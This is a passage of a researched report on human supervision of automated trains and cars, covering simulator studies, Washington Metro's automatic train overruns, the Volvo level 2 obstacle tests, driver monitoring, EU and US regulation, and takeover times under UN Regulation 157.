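Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator with manual and automatic speed control. The drivers took longer to react to unexpected critical events under automatic control. At 160 km/h, a train travels 44 metres during each second of delay.

In the experiment, more experienced drivers matched their reliance on the automation more closely to its reliability. The effect of experience on their reactions was only a trend, which chance could explain. But with 26 drivers, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

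In *Level of automation*, Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012) trained 40 students to drive a simple computer simulation of an intercity train with one of four levels of automation. One group drove manually, a second had signals displayed in the cab, a third had these signals and a system that intervened when the train went too fast, and the fourth had an autopilot. Each student faced a signal failure within the first ten minutes and another after an hour. The researchers measured how far the train was from the danger when the student began emergency braking.

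The autopilot group did worst, and it was the only group that tended to get worse over the hour. The group with in-cab signals and overspeed protection did about as well as the manual group, and the group with in-cab signals alone tended to do better. If these results hold for real drivers, readiness drops at the step to GoA2 rather than declining a little with each added device. But apart from the autopilot group's poor overall result, the differences were only trends, and the participants were students without a professional driver's training or route knowledge.

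Supervision also changes what people pay attention to. A simulator experiment at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, compared manual driving with partial and full supervisory control. Participants had to detect two types of automation failure and react to obstructions on the track. The experimenters occasionally paused the simulation to ask them about the state of the system. According to *Effects of supervisory train control technology on operator attention* (2005), participants with partial automation concentrated on speed, while those with full automation spread their attention more widely but were less aware of speed.

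Wider attention suits a driver whose main job is to look for obstacles. Automatic train protection (ATP) partly makes up for the loss, but it does not help when a train is within the speed limit but going too fast to stop at the platform.

In another German simulator experiment, train drivers reported more fatigue at an intermediate grade of automation than at a high grade, where they worked as remote train operators in a control centre. The 32 professional drivers worked for two hours, rated their sleepiness before and after the session, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Fatigue increased over the two hours. The high-grade group reported a higher workload than the intermediate group.

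The experiment compared two different jobs, and the control-centre staff may have stayed more alert because they had problems to solve. It also measured how people felt, which may not reflect how well they notice hazards. A driver who feels sleepy may still see a hazard that a busier colleague misses.

### What a dead man's handle tests

Railways have long fitted trains with a dead man's handle or pedal in case the driver collapses or falls asleep. The driver has to hold it or press it at intervals, often in response to a reminder, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't. This tests whether someone is in the cab and awake enough to respond to a cue.

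The handle cannot show whether the driver is looking at the track or would recognise a hazard there. The reminder comes often and always calls for the same movement, so drivers can learn to respond out of habit. Drivers rarely see a person on the track, and when they do, no cue tells them to brake.

In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues looked for better signs of low vigilance. In a simulator, 14 professional drivers made three fully automatic runs, during which they only had to operate the dead man's handle and sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second run, they also did a 55-minute memory task intended to tire them. The researchers then compared the first and third runs on eight measures, including missed reminders, reaction times, blinks, breathing and brain activity.

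Only heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, changed significantly. The effect on missed reminders was large, but with a p-value of 0.25 it could easily be due to chance. The effect on reaction times to objects was smaller and also well short of significance.

Even the heart result is hard to use. Bosch and colleagues predicted that fatigue would raise heart rate variability. It fell, yet they describe all the changes as being in the expected direction. A memory task may also tire people differently from watching an empty track, so a sensor based on these results might detect exhaustion but miss boredom.

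### More work in the control centre

Automatic driving also affects people outside the cab. Dressler and colleagues describe a simulation in Utrecht with seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Traffic controllers set routes and manage incidents, while network controllers reschedule and cancel trains. Teams managed a stretch of line through Schiphol Airport, first without ATO and then, after lunch, with every train at GoA2. In each condition, they dealt with delays and then a disruption in which police held a train at the airport and a set of points failed. The table gives their average workload ratings on a seven-point scale.

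| Role | Delays, no ATO | Delays, ATO | Disruption, no ATO | Disruption, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Workload was significantly higher with automatic train operation (ATO) in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. Participants said the ATO sessions were easier because they already knew the scenarios, so the true increase may be larger. But unfamiliar workstations and software bugs may have added work.

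Much of the extra work came from a mismatch between ATO and Dutch procedures. Traffic controllers normally handle a late train by changing when its route is set, without altering its planned times. ATO follows the planned times, so a network controller had to replan the train's path. The traffic management software in the simulation could not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, and better software might remove some of this work. Participants' average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale after the day's sessions.

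Only three drivers rated the delay scenario with ATO, so the ratings provide little evidence about workload, but the drivers' comments are more useful. Some wanted the display to show what ATO was about to do, such as when it would start braking, because they expected to be blamed for its errors. Five of the seven accepted that ATO might have to be compulsory, at least in some areas, to justify its cost, but some said drivers might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time. All seven were test drivers with previous experience of ATO, so other drivers may have different views.

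### Washington Metro's return to automatic driving

Washington's Metro used automatic driving for decades, until a collision near Fort Totten station killed nine people in 2009. Federal investigators blamed a faulty track circuit, a device that detects whether a train is on a stretch of line, according to WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow*. Manually driven trains also rely on track circuits, so switching off automatic driving returned control of speed to drivers but did not repair the fault.

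WMATA, the transit authority that owns Metro, classes the years of manual driving that followed as GoA1 in its *Rail Modernization Program* (2026). It restored ATO on the Red Line on 15 December 2024, on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 and on the remaining lines on 15 June 2025.

More trains then began to stop past the end of the platform. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), Metro's safety regulator, counted 538 of these station overruns from January to late October 2025, up from 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators drove mainly by hand (WMSC, *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run*, 2025). An overrunning train can hit track workers, and its passengers may be unable to escape onto the platform in an emergency (WMSC annual report, 2026).

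Operators caused some of the overruns. By late January 2025, the Red Line had recorded 133 overruns since ATO returned, 119 of them in automatic mode. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports that Metro identified two buttons as possible causes. One cancels the programmed station stop, and the other, ATO Stop, lets the operator interrupt automatic driving. An operator who sees a fast approach and presses ATO Stop may interrupt braking that would have stopped the train in the right place, and so cause an overrun. In signal detection terms, the operator's response is a false alarm.

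Metro told operators on 31 December 2024 not to press the cancel button. They were to press ATO Stop only if the train lost its programmed stop or was still travelling faster than 20 mph at the 150-foot marker. The rule replaced their own judgement with a definite criterion but left little time to apply it, since a train at 20 mph covers 150 feet in about five seconds. In February, a WMSC inspector visited a class of eight operators and confirmed that the instructors were teaching the new rule, but the visit did not show whether operators followed it in the cab.

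In April 2025, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused to let Metro extend automatic train operation (ATO) to other lines. The Red Line had recorded 217 overruns, about 38% of them by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. Metro replied that only three in 10,000 stops ended in an overrun, and that automatic trains had passed no red signals while human operators had passed three. Passing a red signal can lead to a collision, so preventing it is a large benefit, but ATO had made overruns, which are less dangerous, much more common.

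Metro also began sending staff to ride along with operators in March, and by 8 May it had deactivated the cancel button on its older cars. Sundaram (2025) reported to Metro's riders' council in *Automatic Train Operations Update* that by early June, overruns on the Red Line had fallen 70% from their initial level. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of ATO, compared with 40 on the Red Line, and a WMSC engineer attributed the lower number partly to better control of human error. But these measures overlapped, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the retraining. In June, WMSC approved ATO on the last three lines with six conditions, including a review of operator training and disabling the cancel button on the newer 7000-series cars.

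Training and disabled buttons did not stop the overruns. WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for May attribute a significant portion of the remaining overruns to the 7000-series cars, and Metro was extending a software update from 32 of them to 64. In June, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) gave an average of 7.5 overruns a day, which would be about 2,700 a year. In 2025, WMSC had worried about the effects of more than 1,000, according to FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*. WMATA also reported that the average journey had become 1.5 minutes shorter, that operating costs had fallen from $13.25 to $12.38 per mile, and that no train had passed a red signal under ATO since June 2025.

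Some trains passed red signals while operators were driving by hand. According to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024), Metro's plans for restoring ATO kept manual driving for rail yards, severe weather, single-track working and places with work crews on the line. ATO took over routine running and left operators many of the awkward movements, as Bainbridge would have expected.

WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) reports that trains passed 12 red signals in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. Preliminary findings suggest that in one case, in March 2026, the operator had entered stop-and-proceed mode without permission. This mode allows a train to move at up to 15 mph when it is receiving no speed commands. Over two days in June, a WMSC inspector checked seven uses of the mode and found that one was without permission.

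These errors could be a sign that operators are losing practice, but WMSC does not attribute them to ATO or lost skill. The numbers are also small. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of at least 11 of the 23 cases falling in the last six months.

### Remedies

Brandenburger and Naumann propose compulsory periods of manual driving to reduce fatigue and preserve skills such as the feel of traction. They also recommend frequent simulator training in manual driving and disruptions, group debriefings that use anonymous videos or logs, and closer checks of the displays during station stops. They did not run a trial comparing drivers with and without such training or practice.

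Compulsory manual driving has some indirect support. Dressler and colleagues cite a simulator study by a Dutch train operator which suggests that railways may have to restrict ATO to set intervals, because drivers lose track of what the train is doing. The study did not establish which parts of a journey need such limits or test whether the limits work. ATO has reduced the risk of passing red signals in Washington, and manual driving would bring back some of that risk.

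Simulator practice avoids that risk and lets drivers rehearse emergencies they may never meet in service. Washington's retraining is weak evidence for simulator practice, because those classes mainly taught operators when to leave the automation alone. To test it properly, researchers could give some GoA2 drivers regular emergency practice and compare their reactions with those of other drivers.

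Railways could also skip GoA2. The fatigue results from the experiment with 32 drivers support this, but the experiment did not show that control-centre staff handle emergencies better. Los Angeles wants to build a new line that is fully automatic from the start, and Washington has advanced a plan that could move one of its lines beyond GoA2 (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*). Both projects would take years and still face financial and technical obstacles.

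Passengers may also object. Dressler and colleagues surveyed 519 Europeans and found strong support for GoA2 and GoA3 but significantly lower support for GoA4, partly because people worried about safety and the absence of staff. Skipping GoA2 on an open main line also requires sensors that detect a fallen tree at least as reliably as a bored driver does.

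## Car drivers who supervise partial automation

A level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes while its driver must watch the road and step in when needed, even if the car doesn't prompt them. Railways choose and train the people who supervise their automatic trains, but anyone with a driving licence can buy or rent a level 2 car. That driver may have a few seconds to notice a hazard, judge whether the car will deal with it, and brake or steer if it won't.

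The driver of a level 2 car has the unusual task of predicting the car's behaviour as well as the traffic's. ATO does not react to obstacles, so the driver of a GoA2 train knows that braking for a fallen tree is up to them. A level 2 car slows for the vehicle in front many times on an ordinary journey, but may then fail to react to a stationary one.

### Drivers who watch an obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how well people make that prediction. All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars, and their 106 participants were Volvo employees who neither developed automation nor worked as test drivers. On a Swedish test track, each participant sat at the wheel of a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish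 bag.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told in general terms to supervise the car and received no reminders. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one driver started to steer before it braked. At some point in the half-hour, 11 of the 30 took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers got reminders when they looked away too long, and their car did not brake for the obstacle. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits. The remaining 60 took a half-hour course with videos, which explained that the car does not detect objects on the road and that the driver must avoid them. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that the obstacle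 came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading car, and reappeared with about three seconds left.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit it.

| Preparation | Hands | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Free | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Course | Free | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Course | Free | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Course | On the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |
| Course | On the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |

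Inattention in the last moments cannot explain these crashes, because all but one of the drivers watched the road throughout the final two seconds. Among those who took the course, nine of 30 crashed with their hands on the wheel and seven of 30 with their hands free. With groups this small, the true effect of the hands-on rule could be anything from about 15 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to almost 30 more.

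Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mistaken expectation. The drivers saw the obstacle but waited for the car to avoid it. One who hit the bag said they were about to steer but held back because they thought the car would do it. Almost all who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had learned beforehand that it would not. They seem to have trusted half an hour of smooth driving more than the instructions.

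Seeing the car fail once did not solve the problem either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not respond. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag, about the same proportion as among drivers who had seen no drift.

The timing of the drivers' movements fits this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first looked surprised at about the same moment, but the high-trust drivers steered later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, but the other 25 in that group avoided the obstacle. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just hit a rubbish bag may have reported high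 trust to explain the crash.

Expectation also doesn't fully explain the crashes, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent little of the preceding half-hour looking at the road. They may have looked less because they trusted the car more, or they may have needed longer to understand what they saw because they had been looking less.

No group drove the course by hand, so some of the 21 might have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car. Some participants also pointed out that a collision on a test track was probably harmless, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. This supports the view that supervising delays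 action, but the 28% is not a crash rate for real roads.

### What driver monitoring can detect

Carmakers try to keep drivers alert by monitoring them. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared systems on sale around 2017 and found that most measured drivers' engagement by their steering. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver.

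A sensor measures steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel, and the car uses it to infer whether somebody is holding the wheel. Any steady pull counts, even if the driver isn't looking at the road, while a driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel may register as absent. Nudging the wheel has therefore become a small task of its own, much like pressing a train's dead man's pedal. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* forgot to do it while listening to music or on a phone call, and the automation shut off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off.

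The Volvo drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer significantly earlier than those who didn't have to. Pipkorn and colleagues warn against extending this result to every kind of failure. Drivers already holding the wheel may resist by reflex if the car suddenly steers the wrong way. Hands on the wheel also can't hold a phone. In another experiment they discuss, drivers had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to look at the road, and this helped them correct the car when it drifted out of its lane.

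A gaze camera follows the driver's head and eyes and can detect closed eyelids. In the Volvo tests, 11 of 30 drivers without reminders looked away for more than eight seconds. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment, who got reminders based on their gaze, looked away that long, but they had also received fuller instructions. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and gave the reminders according to fixed rules, so the result is closer to the best a camera could achieve than to what a production system does.

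Owners have found ways to fool the driver-monitoring cameras in their cars. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, lists sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner propped in front of the lens. Better software may detect a photograph, but a wandering mind is harder to detect. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that current eye tracking cannot tell whether a driver who looks at the road is thinking about something else. Researchers can partly measure this in a simulator. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* paired eye tracking with a surprise test of which roadside billboards people remembered, but such a test isn't practical during a motorway drive.

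Rewarding drivers for looking ahead may even hide some of the danger. An earlier analysis of the Volvo drivers, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, linked three patterns to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. A simple camera system would rate drivers with the third pattern as excellent supervisors. A better system could check whether drivers are scanning, and treat a slow response to a reminder as a warning sign in itself.

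Cars usually warn the driver with a message first and add sounds if the driver does not respond. The 2017 Tesla software that Cabrall and colleagues describe pulsed the edge of the display two seconds after its first warning and beeped at 15 and 25 seconds. After 30 seconds it began to slow the car, and after 37 it switched on the hazard lights. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in the first 30 seconds. A sequence like this can wake a dozing driver or stop a car whose driver has collapsed, but it is too slow for an obstacle three seconds away. Volvo's system at the time appeared to have a single warning, and Infiniti's had none.

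**Lockout.** The same Tesla software disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive after its final warning. The version that Dutch regulators approved in 2026 can also lock out an inattentive driver temporarily, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*. Lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to the earlier warnings, and the car doesn't need to know what they are thinking. But it returns the driving to somebody who has just failed to pay attention. If that person is falling asleep, manual driving may be more dangerous, and the safest response is to help them stop. A US congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, has objected to a Tesla prompt that instead encouraged drivers whom the car had detected as drowsy to use the automation to stay focused.

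### How people use the systems, and whether they are safer

Half an hour on a test track is too short to show how months of ownership change a driver's habits, but some owners have provided evidence themselves. According to Popa, an NBC News investigation found 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or not paying attention behind the wheel, 17 of them from 2026. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC that the taboo had faded as the system improved. In California, a 22-year-old whose Tesla hit a patrol car told authorities that he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. These cases show that some people sleep at the wheel despite the monitoring, but we can't use them to estimate how many do, because people don't post videos of uneventful drives spent watching the road.

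A more reliable car can be safer even if its driver is less attentive and misses a larger share of its errors, as in the earlier signal-detection example. Suppose an improved car makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, but its driver misses 28% of them, the share in the Volvo tests, instead of 5%. Crashes from missed errors would still fall by 44%. The improved car would be more dangerous only if the driver missed more than half of its errors.

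Real crash data could settle which case applies, but the two sides disagree about the data. Tesla gave regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden its own published safety statistics. Independent researchers told Reuters that the figures were misleading, but the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

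ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. ETSC is campaigning against the approval, and there may be a benefit that research has not found. But ETSC is right to compare the assistance with crash-avoidance technology alone. A level 2 car usually has automatic emergency braking as well, and people tend to use the automation on easier roads, so a low crash rate with the system switched on may have little to do with the automated steering. A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same roads in cars with the same emergency braking, some with level 2 in use and some without.

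### The rules in late 2026

In Europe, the main rules for these cars are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The main dispute has been over hands-off driving. Earlier European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30, while most American states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving.

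In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments that let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, and the car checks that they are looking ahead. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought assistance too close to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs). The working party sent the amendments to a vote in June. A separate proposal from April would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement* (2026)), a speed at which a car travels 108 metres in three seconds.

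The Netherlands went further in April, when RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after more than 18 months of assessment. Dutch drivers who complete a tutorial and pass a quiz may now use it with their hands off the wheel if they stay attentive. Ford and BMW already had European approvals for hands-off driving, but only on motorways. RDW states that the European and American versions of Tesla's system are not comparable (RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*), so the system's American record, good or bad, does not directly apply in Europe.

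By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval without tests of their own. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC had complained that the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads buyers because the system cannot drive without supervision. The new name describes the driver's job more accurately, but the Volvo results suggest that drivers' expectations depend more on how a car behaves than on how it is described.

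American regulators act mainly after cars are on the road. Manufacturers must report crashes that involve these systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate and order recalls. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after reports that they had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. It was examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a Xinhua report reposted by 天天值得买 (2026). A year earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. In June 2026, ETSC said two investigations were still open, one into running red lights and one into failures to warn the driver.

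In principle, a supervisor should correct the errors in these cases. But when a car enters a junction on red, the driver has very little time to intervene, because they must first allow for the chance that the car is about to brake.

Europe has no central agency that collects and investigates crashes involving partial automation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants investigators to treat them like aviation incidents, because a fault in one car's software may be present in thousands of others. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is supervising the Teslas it approved more closely and has promised to contact the authorities in other countries when a problem arises there.

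More than 60% of new cars in China have advanced driver assistance, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). A mandatory national standard for automated driving, which was awaiting approval there in June 2026, strengthens user training and information to prevent misuse and excessive trust. China also helped draft the first global technical regulation for automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted that month. These rules will do little for people supervising a level 2 car unless regulators apply similar requirements to assistance systems.

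### Compared with train drivers

The Volvo course lasted half an hour, and 16 of the 60 people who took it still hit the obstacle. A tutorial and quiz can teach owners what the car cannot do, but they are unlikely to achieve more than the course did. A railway can also call its drivers back for training when it finds a pattern of mistakes, as Washington's Metro did with its overruns. A carmaker can update the software overnight but has no similar authority over its customers.

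The German raters who scored the GoA2 driver's job ranked dependability first. A railway can reject applicants who lack it, but carmakers sell to anyone, and some of the keenest buyers may be people who want to do something else while the car drives. Monitoring and lockout screen out a few inattentive drivers after they have bought the car. Railways also plan shifts and breaks, whereas a motorist can start supervising at the end of a long working day and continue for hours without a break.

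Train and car drivers also differ in how much time they have to react. A train driver can only brake, and trains need a long distance to stop, so the driver often has to act while the hazard is still far away. Car drivers can both brake and steer, so they can still avoid an obstacle that appears three seconds ahead, but small delays matter more. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds that separated the low-trust and high-trust Volvo drivers.

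Most motorists still drive by hand on some journeys, or on the parts of a journey that the automation can't handle. This practice gives them one advantage over train drivers, whose railway would have to schedule it.

### Whether to have the role at all

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* argues that proper use of the system supports the driver and makes roads safer, and that continuous, strict monitoring makes it at least as safe as other driver assistance. Most of the Volvo drivers did avoid the obstacle, which shows that supervision can work. But RDW's argument depends heavily on drivers using the system properly, and on monitoring that can track where drivers look but not what they expect.

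ETSC objects that the driver remains fully responsible while doing a task people are badly suited to. The most direct remedy is to remove the task. Cabrall and colleagues list this first among six approaches. The others are reducing the time spent supervising, changing how the role feels, training and selecting drivers, supporting their understanding, and making use of the surroundings. When they classified the recommendations in influential studies of human supervision, fewer than about 5% of the studies proposed avoiding the role, while around 70% or more proposed supporting people's understanding. That may reflect what researchers are asked to do, since a carmaker that has decided to sell a level 2 system wants to know how to improve it.

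Victor and colleagues' conclusion is closer to the critics' position than one might expect from a carmaker's staff. They see two acceptable designs. In one, the car does not rely on the driver at all while it is driving. In the other, the system is unmistakably an assistant, and the driver keeps sharing control.

A car that never needs its driver has to handle every obstacle by itself, including the stationary vehicle and the rubbish bag, and that is much harder to engineer than a car that handles most of them. Shared control is available now, but drivers lose some of the comfort they pay for. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more often and trust the car less if it kept to its lane less precisely. Carmakers would have trouble advertising a slightly imprecise assistant, but it might be safer to supervise than a more precise one.

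## Taking back control when the machine asks

Drivers of level 3 cars don't have to watch the road constantly, which level 2 drivers did badly in the Volvo tests. But when the car signals them to take over, they have to turn their attention from a phone or a film back to the traffic within seconds. A pilot who sleeps during a flight may also have to return to the controls. The pilot usually has more time, but has to wake up first.

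### From the request to a steady car

Suppose a driver is reading messages on a motorway when the car sounds an alarm because the lane markings ahead have disappeared. The driver has to notice the alarm, put down the phone, look up, understand the traffic, decide whether to brake or steer, act, and then steady the car. Some of these steps overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still checking the mirrors.

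Drivers usually get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. Reaching for the wheel is the same movement whatever is happening on the road, and the alarm alone is enough to prompt it. To understand the traffic, the driver has to gather information. One glance shows where the car behind is, but judging how fast it is approaching takes a longer look.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. But processing the request only means understanding that they have to drive, and understanding the traffic is a separate task. The amount of warning drivers need is a better guide to how long that task takes. In one review that the paper summarises, drivers with seven seconds'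 warning took over after about three seconds on average. Another review nevertheless judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and a third considered ten seconds adequate.

### What lengthens a takeover

Takeover time is the time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. If there is no request, it is measured from when the hazard appears. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds.

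To find out what causes the differences, they compared conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Compared with | Average change in takeover time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available | Less time available | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
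| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Request the driver can anticipate | Unexpected request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Any request | No request | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration | Visual signal only | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

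The largest delay in the table, for drivers given more time, may be harmless because they use some of that time to check the mirrors and adjust their posture. The measurements therefore mix how fast people can take over with how fast they choose to. The delay from holding a phone has no such benefit, but its size is uncertain. A statistical model that also accounted for the other conditions put it at 0.56 seconds instead of 1.33. Age had no consistent effect.

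Only five of the studies used real cars, and the rest used simulators. Participants were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, but an ordinary owner whose car issues a request once a month is more like a participant doing it for the first time.

### Fast takeovers and good ones

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 2019 analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who brakes hard before looking in the mirror would have a very short takeover time. Martens and Zhang add that averages hide the people who took much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

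Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how close the car came to the obstacle, how sharply it braked or swerved, how well it then kept to its lane, and whether it crashed. They have no standard set of measures, so their results are hard to combine. Drivers tend to take over quickly and crash less in simple scenarios without a second task. With a longer warning, they take over more slowly but better. A carmaker that tried only to shorten takeover times could therefore make takeovers worse, for example by giving drivers less notice.

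### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep their lane without supervision. Drivers may activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. According to RDW's *ALKS*, the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and the next raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

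The regulation's term for the request is "transition demand". The table shows what happens when the driver of a car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) does not respond.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other activities on its built-in displays | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration | 133 m |
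| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop and switches on the hazard lights | 333 m |
| About 18 s | Comes to a standstill | 472 m |

The last row assumes that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this stop. Braking from 33.3 m/s then takes 33.3² / (2 × 4), or 139 metres. The car may slow down while it waits, which would shorten the distance, or brake more gently, which would lengthen it.

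For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. In the example, this is about 470 metres before the exit at 120 km/h. A lost load on the road may come into view much closer than that. The car must then issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and brake hard or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The driver's ten seconds therefore depend on the car being able to manage without the driver. After a severe failure, however, the car may begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet all the requirements.

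Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to act. In Zhang and colleagues' model, drivers take an average of 2.15 seconds to take back control after an urgent request with an audible alarm, if they have been doing a hands-free visual task and other traffic is not a factor. The model uses the logarithm of the time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the average by 1.26, low urgency by 1.59, and traffic by 1.20. With all three, the average is about 5.2 seconds.

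Individual drivers' times vary around that average. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. If times varied in the same proportion around 5.2 seconds and followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, four or five drivers in 100 would need more than ten seconds. Some of them would hurry once the seat or wheel began to vibrate, and the automatic stop is meant for the others.

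Drivers must also stay able to respond, so at level 3 they may watch a film but may not sleep. The car must detect at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and issues a request to take over within 15 seconds. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

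During a takeover request, the driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to pass this check. In the Volvo tests, drivers with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road still hit an obstacle, so the check can't show that a driver has understood the traffic.

Two other rules help with the last step, steadying the car. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed, which reduces the risk that the driver thinks the car is still driving itself. But it may give some steering support and reduce it gradually. The rules do less to help the driver leave the other task, since the car turns off a film on its own screen but not the phone in the driver's hand.

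### Carmakers go back to level 2

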